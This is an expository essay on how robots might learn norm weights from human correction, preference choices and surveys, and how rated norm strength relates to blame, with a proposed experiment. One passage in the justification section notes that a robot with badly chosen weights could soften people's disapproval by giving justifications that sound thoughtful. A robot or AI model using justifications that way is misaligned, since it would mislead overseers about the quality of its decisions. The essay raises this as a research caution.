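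A teacher can correct a wrong weight by telling the robot which of two norms matters more. Suppose the robot gives a weight of 4 to announcing itself and 5 to avoiding delay, so it walks in unannounced. If a nurse tells it that announcing itself matters more, the robot learns that this norm needs the greater weight, but not whether the weight should be 5.1 or 50. Even many such comparisons would give it only the order of the norms.

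A deontic word gives the robot more information, but from only one person. In the invented ward survey, 36 people gave announcing a mean strength of 8.6. Suppose a nurse now calls it "required", a word with a mean of 10.30 on Malle's scale, and the robot maps strength to weight exponentially, with a factor of 2.5 per point. If the robot counts her as a 37th rater, the mean strength rises to about 8.65 and the weight by about 4%. If it replaces the survey mean with her rating, the strength rises to 10.30 and the weight becomes nearly five times as large.

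Malle and colleagues don't say which rule the robot should use. Counting the nurse as one more rater seems right if she is answering the same question as the survey, but it is too cautious if she is describing a situation the survey left out, such as a patient who is easily startled, because the other 36 people never considered it.

A correction can also be ambiguous. If the nurse just says "No, announce yourself", the robot may have mistaken the room for a hallway, lacked the norm, or given it too little weight. A robot that always responded by raising the weight might announce itself to sleeping patients. In the first version of the game, teachers avoid this problem by stating the context and choosing the type of correction. In later versions, the robot would have to infer the type from what people say.

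Changing the weights won't correct every error. Malle and colleagues point out that giving one action priority over another often means doing it first. A robot that enters the room and then announces itself has obeyed a norm to announce itself, whatever the norm's weight. The designers would have to rewrite the norm to require the announcement before the entry, for example in the temporal logic that Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner uses.

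### What simulated teachers taught a robot

Malle also worked on a program that learns from corrections. *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) combines two ways of teaching. A teacher can *instruct* the robot by naming the action it should have taken, or *evaluate* the action it took by giving it a numerical score.

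The robot moved around a grid of 5 by 10 cells in five colours. It had to reach a cell of the goal colour without entering cells of prohibited colours, which stood for rooms where it wasn't allowed. At first it didn't know what any of the colours were worth. It kept an estimated value for each colour, and after every piece of feedback it changed the estimates and worked out a new policy:

1. From the current colour values w, the robot computes π(a | s; w), the probability that it will take action a in cell s. Actions that lead to more valuable cells get higher probabilities.
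2. After an instruction, it adjusts w to make the recommended action more probable. It stores past instructions and tries to maximise the product of the probabilities of all the recommended actions.
3. After an evaluation f, it adjusts w to reduce the loss −f × log π(a | s; w), where a is the action it took. A positive f makes that action more probable and a negative f makes it less probable. An evaluation of −2 has twice the effect of −1.

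Because all cells of one colour share a value, a correction in one prohibited cell also changes how the robot treats the others.

All the teachers in this experiment were programs. Several only evaluated the robot's moves, and their success depended on what they took into account. One judged each move by its long-term consequences, assuming that the robot would keep behaving as it currently did. With this teacher, a robot set to count distant rewards reached the goal but broke many norms, while one set to count mainly immediate rewards broke few norms but hardly ever reached the goal. Another teacher judged only the latest move, assumed perfect behaviour afterwards, and subtracted extra points for an immediate violation. Robots set to count distant rewards learned well from this teacher.

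Hsiung and colleagues then mixed this kind of evaluation with instruction in seven proportions, choosing at random between the two at each step. More instruction tended to reduce violations, while more evaluation tended to help the robot reach the goal. The best compromise appeared to be 70% instruction and 30% evaluation. But the proportions made only a modest difference, so 70/30 is at most a reasonable starting point for another program, and it doesn't show how nurses should divide their time.

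The experiment also doesn't show that a robot can learn how *strong* a norm is. Hsiung and colleagues measured how often the robot broke norms and reached the goal, and different colour values can produce the same behaviour. If there is always a short way round a prohibited room, the robot will avoid it whether the penalty for entering is 10 or 10,000. To distinguish these values, a teacher would have to correct the robot in situations where it can avoid the room only by giving up something else.

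### How people teach

Experiments suggest that people naturally combine instruction and evaluation when they teach robots. *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* describes a study in which people taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. They could either instruct the robot or evaluate the actions it proposed, and 89.5% used both methods. Their choice depended on how difficult the task was, what the robot had just done and how well it had been learning. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022) similarly reports that people chose between the methods according to how expert the robot seemed and how much progress it was making.

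The same paper improved the learning program by letting teachers say which rooms were acceptable, so they no longer had to correct individual steps within a room. The robot learned faster and performed better, but this result also comes from simulated teachers. The human experiments show how people choose to teach, but they don't show that a robot using this program would learn the right norms from them.

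Hsiung and colleagues were optimistic about human teachers because people choose when to instruct or evaluate, whereas the simulated teachers chose at random. But earlier research they cite found that people's evaluations can depend on the learner's current behaviour, and in the simulations the robot learned inconsistently from a teacher that evaluated this way. For example, someone might praise a robot for knocking too softly because last week it didn't knock at all, then stop praising the same knock once the robot should know better. The program could wrongly treat that praise as approval of the soft knock itself.

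Teachers can also describe what matters without telling the robot what to do. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes instructions, which give information about the desired behaviour, from descriptions, which give information about the rewards behind it. "Announce yourself now" is an instruction, and "announcing yourself is expected here" is a description. The paper's mathematical model implies that instructions work better when the learner has little autonomy, and descriptions when it has more. Deontic words should therefore be most useful for a robot that will later have to make trade-offs by itself.

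### Learning weights from choices between plans

A teacher can also correct a robot without explaining anything, by choosing between two plans. Suppose a robot can help people or clean dirty tiles, and each additional person or tile adds the same value as the last. If someone prefers helping two people to cleaning three tiles, helping one person is worth more than 1.5 tiles to them. If they also prefer cleaning three tiles to helping one person, helping one person is worth less than three tiles. These two choices put the ratio between 1.5 and 3. Separate ratings of 9 for helping and 6 for cleaning couldn't establish this range, because the raters never considered how much cleaning they would give up to help someone.

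Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, built a program that learns from such choices in two stages. It first watches demonstrations by different experts and infers a reward function for each, a neural network that scores the robot's actions. It then shows someone pairs of plans and learns how much weight to give each reward function. A plan's total score is

S = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + …

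where r_1 is the plan's score under the first reward function and w_1 is that function's weight. The probability that the person prefers plan A to plan B is

P(A over B) = exp(S_A) / (exp(S_A) + exp(S_B))

This is a version of the Bradley-Terry model. People sometimes answer inconsistently, so a choice makes some weights less probable without ruling any out. The program looks for pairs whose answers would narrow the remaining possibilities the most.

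In one simulation, a robot trained with MORAL had 75 steps to rescue six people from a burning room and operate a fire extinguisher. After 25 choices, it rescued 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. A program that learned only from choices needed 1,000 of them to rescue 5.62 people, and it spent only 12 steps at the extinguisher. The comparison isn't quite fair, since MORAL also had 50 demonstrations of rescuing people and a built-in reward for fighting the fire. But it shows that few choices may be enough when a robot already has roughly the right goals and only has to learn how to balance them.

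As in Hsiung and colleagues' work, no people took part. A program produced the demonstrations, and fixed rules answered the questions. When Peschl and colleagues replaced even 10% of the answers with random ones, the results became much less accurate. People's answers would probably be noisier than that. In the driving study by Helou and colleagues, a typical person disagreed with the crowd's verdict about 16% of the time. About 32% of the answers would have to be random to produce that much disagreement, since half of the random answers would be right by luck. With 30% random answers, MORAL still did slightly better than a version that got perfect answers but chose its questions at random, so choosing good questions helps a lot.

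The driving study provides the human evidence that MORAL lacks. Its participants, who had to have driven at least 20,000 miles in North America and passed a test with some easy pairs, made 40,560 choices. One pair of videos showed a car that drove slightly on the wrong side of the road and a car that stayed on its own side but came far too close to a vehicle on its right. The experts' rulebook ranked keeping to the correct side higher, but all 14 people who saw the pair preferred the car that slightly violated that rule. A single rating for each norm can't express this preference, because it doesn't distinguish a small violation from a large one.

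Some of the choices revealed mistakes in the rules themselves. In one pair, 33 of 34 people preferred the drive that scored worse on the rule about keeping clear of pedestrians. The car in the other drive was going much faster, and Helou and colleagues concluded that the rule should take more account of speed. Other choices showed that they needed new rules, including one about giving way at crossings.

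These examples have the same problem as the nurse's ambiguous "No". A choice shows that a plan is worse but doesn't identify the mistake behind it. A program that can only adjust weights will change them even when the norm is missing or badly defined. Chang and colleagues found that definitions can matter as much as priorities. When they redefined driving on the correct side to depend on the centre of the car instead of its whole outline, their rulebook's ranking changed for 69 pairs and matched people's choices less often. Helou and colleagues recommend asking people to comment on each choice, which would help designers tell these mistakes apart.

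### Close calls and rare disasters

Choices are least informative when people hardly care which plan they pick. *DriveJudge* (2026), a dataset for judging simulated drives, includes pairs in which one car creeps forward and another stays still, and both are safe. Forcing people to pick one adds noise. Designers could let people answer "no difference", but they should also ask whether both plans are fine or both are equally bad. If two plans break different norms and seem equally bad, that answer is as useful as a direct trade-off.

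Learning from choices is more dangerous when the worst violations are rare. In one pair of videos used by Helou and colleagues, one video showed a collision with a vehicle and the other a collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. Of the 34 people who saw the pair, 29 preferred the collision with the vehicle. Two of the models trained on the crowd's choices, the logistic regression and a more complex random forest, ranked hitting the person as the better outcome. This mistake is impossible under the experts' rulebook, which ranks avoiding harm to vulnerable road users above everything else.

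About 14% of the pairs involved a collision of some kind, so accidents in general weren't rare in the data. But these models are trained to match as many choices as possible, and a wrong answer about a pedestrian counts no more than one about lane position. Designers could give serious violations more influence in training. They could also fix the weights of safety norms in advance and learn only the others from choices.

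The rival program in MORAL's tests had a different problem with rare events. In one simulation, a robot was supposed to deliver packages, help people and clean tiles without breaking vases. The rival program failed to learn to avoid the vases with two of the three sets of preferences. Peschl and colleagues suspected that plans with few broken vases seldom appeared among the pairs it asked about, which left little chance to express a preference for them.

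MORAL's demonstrators all avoided the vases, so it learned to protect them. It still protected them when Peschl and colleagues gave it 25 answers that all favoured breaking more vases. This makes it resistant to malicious users as long as the demonstrators behave well, but it would also prevent ordinary users from correcting a bad habit that all the demonstrators shared.

Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that their method is harder to interpret than some of its predecessors. Each weight applies to a demonstrator's whole reward function, so the hospital couldn't look up how much weight the robot gives to privacy. With ratings, a designer can at least tell a patient's family that 35 people considered a norm relevant and how strong they thought it was. A practical system might use choices to find where the rated weights give bad results, then ask people which norm, definition or weight to change.

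### Language models as readers of deontic words

Designers of a text-based Norm Learning Game might use a language model to turn people's remarks into changes to the norm base. The model would have to distinguish "you must knock" from "you should knock", and both from casual advice, but the ratings that Park and colleagues got from GPT-4o depended almost entirely on whether a sentence contained a deontic word. They use the term *deontological keyword bias* for cases where such a word leads a model to label something an obligation when people don't.

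They also took 445 sentences from each collection and asked models whether each one was deontic, yes or no. Adding a modal expression to the everyday sentences raised GPT-4o's share of yes answers from 2% to 98%, and negative forms such as "must not" had the same effect. The smallest Llama model tested was less affected, rising from 0% to 54%.

Some of these answers are defensible. "You must take an umbrella" is a deontic sentence in the grammatical sense, even if nobody has a duty to carry one. But the effect persisted when Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence expressed an obligation or whether it required compliance in all cases.

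The opposite error, failing to recognise a duty in a sentence without a modal expression, could be just as harmful on a ward. GPT-4o recognised only 6% of such sentences as deontic. People often correct each other without a modal, for example by saying "Mr Lee is asleep" to someone who is talking loudly. A model with this bias might miss that correction and then turn "you must try the soup" into a strict prescription. Park and colleagues reported reducing the bias by giving the models examples with the reasoning behind each answer. They tested models from 2024, and newer ones may make better use of context.

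Even a model that detected every obligation would still have to rate how strong each one is. The models in this study responded nearly as strongly to "should" as to "must", so detecting an obligation can't replace rating it. It would be safer for the robot to state its interpretation, using a familiar comparison, and let the teacher correct it: "So announcing myself matters more than saving time, but less than letting the patient sleep?"

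Language models also use fewer words of positive obligation than people do. Hart and colleagues found this in all their comparisons, including one that used about 19 million words from 11 models answering requests for advice and moral judgment. The paper is inconsistent about "must". The abstract lists it among the words that models underuse, but the introduction lists it among those that models use at least as often as people. The human sample in the comparison with 11 models was unusual because Hart and colleagues excluded answers shorter than 50 words, which removed nearly half of the human answers but almost none of the models'.

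The difference would matter if researchers replaced Hsiung and colleagues' simple teaching programs with language models. The models' feedback would probably contain fewer everyday phrases like "you have to" than a nurse's would. A robot that practised only with language models might do well in testing and then misjudge how strict real people are being. Hart and colleagues counted words and did not test whether robots make this mistake.

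### Missing a norm or misjudging its weight

A better weight helps only if the robot notices that the norm applies. *NormAct* provides some evidence on how often AI planners fail to notice. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro in 550 simulated scenes with everyday tasks, such as fetching something or crossing a road. Without any hint about norms, the planners reached their goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the relevant norm in only 24.7%. *NormAct* also repeated the trials with a broad hint, such as "traffic rules", and with the exact rule, and used a classifier to assign a main cause to each failure.

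| Share of all trials | No hint | Broad hint | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the norm | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |
| Reached the goal and followed the norm | 20.3% | 34.5% | 50.6% |
| Failed because the planner didn't infer the norm | 47.3% | 32.8% | 12.5% |
| Failed by sacrificing the norm or the goal | 6.8% | 18.0% | 21.9% |

Without a hint, about 59% of failures came from not inferring the norm, and about 9% came from sacrificing the norm or the goal. When the planners had the exact rule, these shares were 25% and 44%.

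The planners often seemed to have learned the norm but not to recognize that it was relevant. When Gemini 3 Pro received a description of the relevant objects that didn't mention any norm, its compliance rose from 21.6% to 67.1%, nearly as high as with the exact rule (70.4%). Giving it five general norms retrieved from NormBank raised compliance only to 24.5%, although nobody separately checked whether those five were relevant. A larger norm base will therefore do little for a robot that doesn't detect the relevant objects, such as a dirty plate.

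NormAct's scenes contain no unavoidable conflicts, so it can't establish that the weights are the remaining problem once a robot recognises its norms. The researchers checked that every scene had a plan that both reached the goal and followed the norm. A good planner that gave any importance to both would choose that plan, whatever the exact weights. The failures labelled as trade-offs may therefore come from poor planning, and raising the norm's weight might only make the robot abandon its task more often.

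*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can learn norms they have never encountered. An agent enters a simulated community, such as a café, with a hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule, such as which door to use. It has 200 steps to watch the other characters and see who gets a red X for breaking the rule. It must then complete new tasks without breaking the rule. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm.

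The models learned mainly from their own violations. In one trial, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves that broke this imaginary rule go unpunished, but revised its belief only after getting a red X itself. People who tried the task said they relied mostly on watching others or used both kinds of evidence. A robot that learned like these models would have to offend someone before it learned each local custom, so there is good reason to train it in a game first.

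NormGym has the same limitation as NormAct for studying weights. Each community has one rule, every violation brings the same red X, and a planner that knows the rule can always complete the task without breaking it. To test whether a robot misjudges the weight of its norms, researchers would need scenes where the robot knows every relevant norm and every available plan breaks at least one. They would also need people's judgments of which violation is worse.

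## Testing the weights against blame

If a robot's norm weights are right, then when it breaks one norm to keep another, people should mind less than if it had broken the other norm. Malle similarly predicted in 2020 that if we know how strong a norm is, we also know how bad or wrong it is to violate it. He added that some moral disagreements might arise because people differ in how strong they consider a norm. His four studies couldn't test either idea because participants only ranked and rated words.

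No published study seems to relate the rated strength of norms to how much people blame a robot for breaking them. The closest evidence comes from judgments of human violators.

*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* compares how inappropriate people found various violations with how they would react to them. The more inappropriate a violation seemed on average, the more often people chose to punish it, for example with gossip (rank correlations above 0.65), and the less often they chose to do nothing. However, the same participants gave both answers, and someone who has just called an act very inappropriate may feel bound to punish it. They were also rating the violation, whereas a norm's strength is supposed to be known before anyone violates it.

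*How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments* compares two predictors of how wrong an act seems in different relationships. The norms of the relationship explained 30% of the variance in people's judgments, while ratings of how likely the action was explained only 8%. This supports the idea that demand matters more than prevalence. The 30% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55 and leaves most of the variance unexplained, though some of that is presumably noise in individual answers. The paper also notes that the coefficient for relational norms was more than 80 times as large as the one for likelihood, but that comparison means little unless both predictors use the same units.

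Norm strength may also affect blame indirectly. García Olier and Kneer found that it is linked to perceived causation, which people consider when they decide how much to blame someone.

### Four kinds of moral judgment

Malle's prediction refers to how "bad or wrong" a violation is, but he soon argued that judging something bad is different from judging it wrong. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of moral judgment. The times in the table are his estimates of how quickly people can make each kind, and he describes some of the other entries as speculative.

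| Kind | Example | What people judge | Main information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | "That's bad" | Anything, including accidents | Behaviour and outcome | 0.3 to 0.6 s |
| Norm judgment | "That's forbidden" | An intentional action, usually before anyone performs it | The action | Unknown |
| Wrongness judgment | "That was morally wrong" | An intentional action that someone has performed | The action and the person's mental states | 0.8 s |
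| Blame judgment | "You're to blame for that" | A person, for an intentional act or an unintentional outcome | Outcome, causation, intention, reasons and preventability | 1.6 s |

Ratings of norm strength are norm judgments. Malle hypothesizes that the seriousness of the violated norm helps set an initial level of blame, which people then raise or lower as they learn why and how the violation happened. Strength should therefore predict wrongness better than it predicts blame, unless a study keeps intentions, reasons and circumstances the same for every violation.

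Malle draws some of his evidence for the distinctions from ordinary usage. In a random sample of 100 uses of "morally wrong", only one referred to behaviour that was arguably unintentional. He also cites an experiment in which people judged the theft of clothes worth $1,000. Whether the thief was their mother, a classmate or a foreigner affected how bad the theft seemed, but not how wrong.

Another of Malle's findings seems to conflict with the idea of graded norms. In a corpus of a billion words of American English, people used "bad" 216 times as often in graded phrases such as "how bad" or "pretty bad" as in categorical ones. For "permissible" and other norm words, this ratio was between 0.2 and 1.5. Malle concludes that most norm judgments appear to be categorical, though only a year earlier he argued that norm strength comes in degrees. Both claims could be true if people express degrees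 by changing the norm word, for example by saying "frowned upon" instead of "slightly forbidden". But it may be unnatural to ask people in a survey *how* permissible something is.

### The same norm, broken by two robots

Suppose two hospital robots each hand over medication without checking the patient's wristband. In the invented ward survey, the prohibition against this had a mean strength of 10.7, so a planner that used the ratings would give both violations the same penalty. But people would probably blame the two robots very differently. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) explain such differences with a *step model*, in which the questions people ask about a violation depend on whether they consider it intentional.

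The first robot skipped the check on purpose to save ten seconds. Once people decide that a violation was intentional, they consider the reasons for it. Saving ten seconds doesn't justify the risk of giving someone the wrong drug, so people blame this robot heavily. If the patient had been in anaphylactic shock and needed adrenaline at once, the robot would have had a good reason to skip the check, and people would blame it little or not at all.

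The second robot tried to check, but its scanner was stuck on the previous reading and reported a match. People would regard the mistake as unintentional, so they would ask whether the robot should have prevented it and whether it could have. The robot should have, because it had a duty to confirm the patient's identity. If the scanner had been flashing a warning, the robot could also have prevented the mistake, so people would still blame it a good deal. If nothing revealed the fault, they would have little reason to blame the robot and might instead blame whoever maintains the scanner.

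Experiments on human agents support the broad pattern. Malle's review describes several that varied a person's intention and the outcome separately. Judgments of wrongness and blame were mildest when the person neither intended nor caused harm, harsher for accidents, harsher still for failed attempts to do harm, and harshest for intentional harm. In studies that compared the judgments, the outcome affected blame more than it affected wrongness or permissibility.

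The psychologist Mark Alicke has argued instead that people first react to the event and then interpret the person's causal role and state of mind to fit that reaction. Malle considers the evidence for this view indirect and reports that people change their blame systematically when they receive new information. But he accepts that bias can affect blame, especially when people have to imagine what someone could have known or done. To the extent that Alicke is right, blame is a less reliable standard for checking norm weights.

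### When permissible acts are wrong

If people used "impermissible", "wrong" and "blameworthy" interchangeably, it would matter little which word designers put in a survey. Several studies, including the wording experiment by O'Hara and colleagues, suggest that the differences are small. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal found no difference between the average ratings for these words, and Malle cites a study by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery in which good and bad luck affected all the judgments in much the same way.

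Malle suspects that the design of these studies hid a difference. Participants judged acts that someone had already performed, which may have led them to treat a question about permission as one about wrongness. They also answered on rating scales, although people normally treat permission as a yes-or-no matter.

As evidence of a difference, he cites *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015), which used a dilemma about diverting a train so that it would kill one person instead of several. When asked beforehand, 65% of people said that diverting it was permissible. If everyone else considered it wrong, we would expect about 35% of a second group to call it wrong after the fact, but 49% did. The 14-point gap is suggestive at best. The two experiments had 316 participants in total, and even if half had answered each question, the margin of error on the gap would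 be about 11 points.

In *Within your rights*, Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya attribute the earlier results to the choice of examples. They looked for acts that people have a right to do but probably shouldn't. In one story, an airline passenger refuses to change seats so that newlyweds can sit together. In another, a man mows his lawn early on a Sunday although he knows it will probably wake the neighbours. Some participants read these stories, and others read versions in which the person made the considerate choice. All of them answered on sliders from 0 to 100. The table shows how far the average ratings of the inconsiderate acts were from a neutral point.

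| Experiment | People | Good or bad, right or wrong | Permissibility | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 311 | 17.1 towards bad | 8.6 towards permissible | Not measured |
| 1b | 318 | 8.0 towards wrong | 13.0 towards permissible | Not measured |
| 2 | 316 | 16.1 towards bad | 14.3 towards permissible | 13.8 towards blameworthy |
| 3 | 237 | 8.3 towards wrong | 23.0 towards permissible | No clear verdict |

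So people sometimes consider an act both wrong and permissible. The averages were fairly close to neutral, though, and varied between stories. The second and third experiments included more serious cases, such as a man who refuses to share his well during a drought, and the pattern remained.

The third experiment also found that the more strongly people thought someone had a right to act in a certain way, the more permissible they found the act, but their view of the person's rights did not predict how wrong they found it. Both wrongness and permissibility predicted blame, and the coefficient for wrongness was about three times as large. How obligatory or optional the act seemed did not predict blame. This last result is only weak evidence against Malle's prediction, even though obligatoriness is the closest thing to norm strength that Murray and colleagues measured. They deliberately chose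 acts that people consider optional, and obligation can hardly predict blame when nobody has much of an obligation.

A planner with weights based only on permissibility would not penalise the early lawn mowing. The robot would never do anything forbidden, but it would often be inconsiderate. Ratings of human behaviour may also be too lenient for robots. A passenger may keep his seat because he has a right to it, but a delivery robot has no comparable right to stay in a crowded lift. Designers could avoid both problems by asking people how much they would object to the robot's act, as well as whether it is allowed.

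### Common violations and unrequired favours

People may also judge a violation more mildly because it is common. Law, Wu and Capozzoli tested this in five main studies and a supplementary one, with 2,562 Americans in total. They measured how common various behaviours seemed and how much people thought others approved of them. Participants judged disapproved behaviours less harshly when they were common, and judged approved behaviours as more moral when they were rare. The effect also appeared when the researchers changed how common the same act was, so it doesn't merely reflect other differences between common and rare acts.

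If most nurses on a ward interrupt patients, a robot that interrupts may get less blame than the norm's rated strength would predict. The rating could still be accurate, since patients may want everyone to stop interrupting. A test that compares rated strength with blame should therefore measure separately how common the behavior is.

People are also influenced by how much they think others disapprove. In *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions*, 237 Japanese students read about violations without an obvious victim, such as wearing everyday clothes to a wedding. They rated their outrage and estimated what proportion of Japanese people would condemn the act. Malle's question about what a community wants draws on the same kind of belief, so it might predict people's anger even when nobody is harmed, which a rating of harm couldn't do.

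Praise is a poor guide to the strength of a prescription. People tend to praise acts that go beyond duty more than acts that duty requires, but they are readier to blame someone for neglecting a duty than for withholding a favour. When they hear someone praise an act in an unfamiliar place, they may infer that the act is less common and less required there. If visitors warmly thanked the nurse-assistant robot for fetching them coffee but said nothing when it answered a patient's question, and the robot learned its weights from praise, it would give fetching coffee priority over answering the patient.

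### How people judge robots

The link between strength and blame may be different for robots than for people. In their 2015 experiments, Malle and colleagues described either a human or a robot who could sacrifice one person for the good of many. Participants more strongly expected the robot to make the sacrifice, and they blamed the robot more than the human for not making it. They generally considered the sacrifice permissible for a human, yet they blamed a human more for choosing it than for doing nothing.

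Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About*, reported further evidence of this asymmetry from three studies and examined the effect of a robot's appearance. People tend to judge a robot more as they would judge a human when it looks human than when it looks mechanical. Ratings for a ward robot should therefore come from people who have seen a picture of that robot. When a robot can rescue either one innocent victim or two people who caused the accident, people tend to prefer that it rescue the innocent person, so they do not always want robots to save the greatest number.

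In other experiments, participants blamed robots less than they blamed humans. *Guilty Artificial Minds (2021)* compares a human, a company and a robot that either knew or didn't know about a possible harm, which then either happened or didn't. Participants gave all three agents nearly the same wrongness ratings, but they blamed the robot somewhat less than the human in every condition. The difference in blame wasn't statistically significant when the agent didn't know about the possible harm and no harm occurred.

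The experiments suggest two reasons why people might judge robots differently. People may demand different things of robots, as they did when they expected the robot to sacrifice one person. Strength ratings can include this difference if the survey asks about a robot. Or people may find an act equally wrong whoever does it but hesitate to blame a machine, as in *Guilty Artificial Minds*. Strength ratings shouldn't include that difference, because a robot that people are reluctant to blame can do just as much damage. Malle's review cites later dilemma experiments that found a similar separation. Differences in blame between humans and machines followed the justifications that people granted each, but judgments of what each should do did not.

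In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, participants blamed the robot less when harm occurred than when it didn't. Perhaps serious harm makes people look for a responsible human, such as the manufacturer. Designers shouldn't fit norm weights directly to the blame that robots receive, because if this pattern held on a ward, the most harmful violations would get the lowest weights.

Some people refuse to blame robots. Lee, de Kort and IJsselsteijn (2021) studied reactions to a robot that admits its own wrongdoing. In two online studies with videos, some of the results suggested that people may punish a robot because it seems to lack emotions. In a third study, participants in a laboratory were unwilling to blame or punish the robot. If most answers to a blame question are zero, there is too little variation in blame for deontic strength to predict. Researchers could still ask whether the act was wrong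 and what the robot should have done instead.

### Justifying a violation

A robot that breaks the weaker of two norms can tell people why. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 participants on robots that faced norm conflicts. An explanation gives only the robot's reason for acting, such as "I came in because the door was open." A justification also names the norm or value the action upheld, such as "I came in without announcing myself because you had fallen, and your safety matters more."

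Justifications reduced disapproval and restored trust more than mere explanations did, even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. The paper interprets this to mean that people can blame a robot for a particular violation while recognizing that it is generally competent to make such decisions.

A planner with norm weights could supply the content of a justification, because it has already compared the norm it kept with the one it broke. This also suggests a more specific version of Malle's prediction, that if a robot intentionally breaks norm A to keep norm B, blame should rise with the strength of A and fall with the strength of B. Malle's framework supports this, since he holds that a justification reduces blame only if the community accepts it, for instance because the act upheld an important norm.

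The same results suggest that a robot with badly chosen weights could soften people's reactions to its poor decisions by giving justifications that sound thoughtful. Researchers who use blame to check a robot's weights should therefore record people's judgments before they hear any justification.

### Deciding how sharply to object

Robots may also need severity ratings when a person breaks the norm. A nurse might ask a robot to leave a trolley in front of a fire exit, or a visitor might ask it for another patient's test results. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* that robots should be able to reject commands like these and that the phrasing of the rejection matters.

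Jackson, in a doctoral dissertation, presents evidence that a robot should match its politeness to the severity of a violation, responding gently to small faults and bluntly to serious ones. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality for Robotic Norm Violation*, warn that a response that is too harsh or too mild may make communication less effective and damage people's rapport with the robot. They want robots to consider how much good moral influence a response could have, as well as its social effects.

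Malle's scale could help a robot choose how strongly to object, and it may suit this purpose better than planning. The robot could match five objections to the five levels of prohibition, from "Would you mind lowering your voice?" for something frowned upon to "No, that's forbidden" for the most serious requests. It would need only the order of the levels, not probabilities or sums.

But norm strength alone can't determine a proportional response, for the same reason it can't determine blame. A visitor who asks for test results because he thinks he is allowed to see them deserves a milder refusal than one who is trying to blackmail the patient. The size of the breach matters too. Reading one line over someone's shoulder and copying an entire medical file may violate the same privacy norm, and a robot that responded only to the norm would use the same tone for both.

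The wording can also mislead people about whether a norm applies. Jackson found that when a robot responds to an immoral command with a clarifying question, such as "Do you mean the red file or the blue one?", it can imply that it would carry out the command. This can weaken people's own application of the norm. The dissertation presents and evaluates an algorithm to fix this. Similarly, a robot that says only "I can't reach that shelf" suggests that it would help if it could reach.

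### What a fair test would look like

A proper test of Malle's prediction would need many norms. Suppose researchers collect 80 from a hospital. Some should be strong norms whose violation does little visible harm, such as the norm against reading a sleeping patient's diary, even if the reader puts it back. Others should be weak norms whose violation can have serious consequences, as when a visitor who isn't offered water faints. If every strong norm in the sample also prevented serious harm, the study couldn't separate the effect of strength from that of harm.

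1. One group rates how strongly the ward wants a robot to follow each norm, and another group does the same for a nurse. Neither group reads about any violation.
2. A third group rates how bad the typical outcome of each violation would be, without seeing the strength ratings.
3. Further groups read about a robot or a nurse who breaks each norm intentionally and without a good excuse. Some people rate how wrong the act was and others how much the robot or nurse is to blame.
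4. The researchers fit two models to most of the norms and use them to predict the judgments of the rest. They repeat this until every norm has been left out once.

Separate groups prevent people from making their blame match a strength rating they have just given. With 40 raters per norm and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, each group's averages would have a reliability of about 0.98, so noise in the ratings would hardly limit the predictions. The two models could be

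baseline: B = a + cH

with strength: B = a + cH + dS

where B is the average blame for breaking a norm, H is the rated harm and S is the rated strength. The researchers estimate a, c and d from the data. A good result would be a clearly smaller prediction error for the second model on norms it hasn't seen. They should report the results for the robot and the nurse separately, and repeat the analysis with wrongness in place of blame.

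The number of norms matters more here than the number of raters. If strength and blame had a correlation of 0.4 after the researchers allowed for harm, 80 norms would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.20 to 0.57. With only 20 norms, it would run from about −0.07 to 0.72, so the researchers couldn't rule out that strength adds nothing beyond harm.

Testing Malle's suggestion about moral disagreement requires a different design, in which the same people rate norm strength and blame a few weeks apart. If he is right, people who rate a norm as unusually strong should also blame its violators more than others do, even after the researchers adjust for a general tendency to give high ratings.

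A second stage should vary the circumstances so that some violations are accidents and others have good reasons behind them. Blame should then decrease even though the norms' strength stays the same. That would confirm the step model and wouldn't count against the ratings. It also wouldn't count against the ratings if people blamed robots less than nurses overall, as long as they still blamed violations of stronger norms more.

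The last stage should use unavoidable conflicts between norms. Researchers could show some people a robot that breaks one norm to keep another, show others a robot that does the reverse, and check whether people object less to the choice with the lower violation cost. This stage is essential because even a perfect correlation between strength and blame wouldn't settle the ratios between weights. Some of the conflicts should therefore set one strong norm against several weak ones, or a certain violation against a possible one.

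Several results would count against using the ratings. If strength did not improve the predictions for new norms, designers could ask about harm alone. If strength predicted blame for nurses but neither blame nor wrongness for robots, designers would have no grounds for using the ratings in a robot, even if Malle were right about people. The most damaging result would be if people objected more in many of the conflicts when the robot broke the lower-rated norm. If that happened even in simple choices between one certain violation and another, no mapping that preserved the order of the ratings could correct it.
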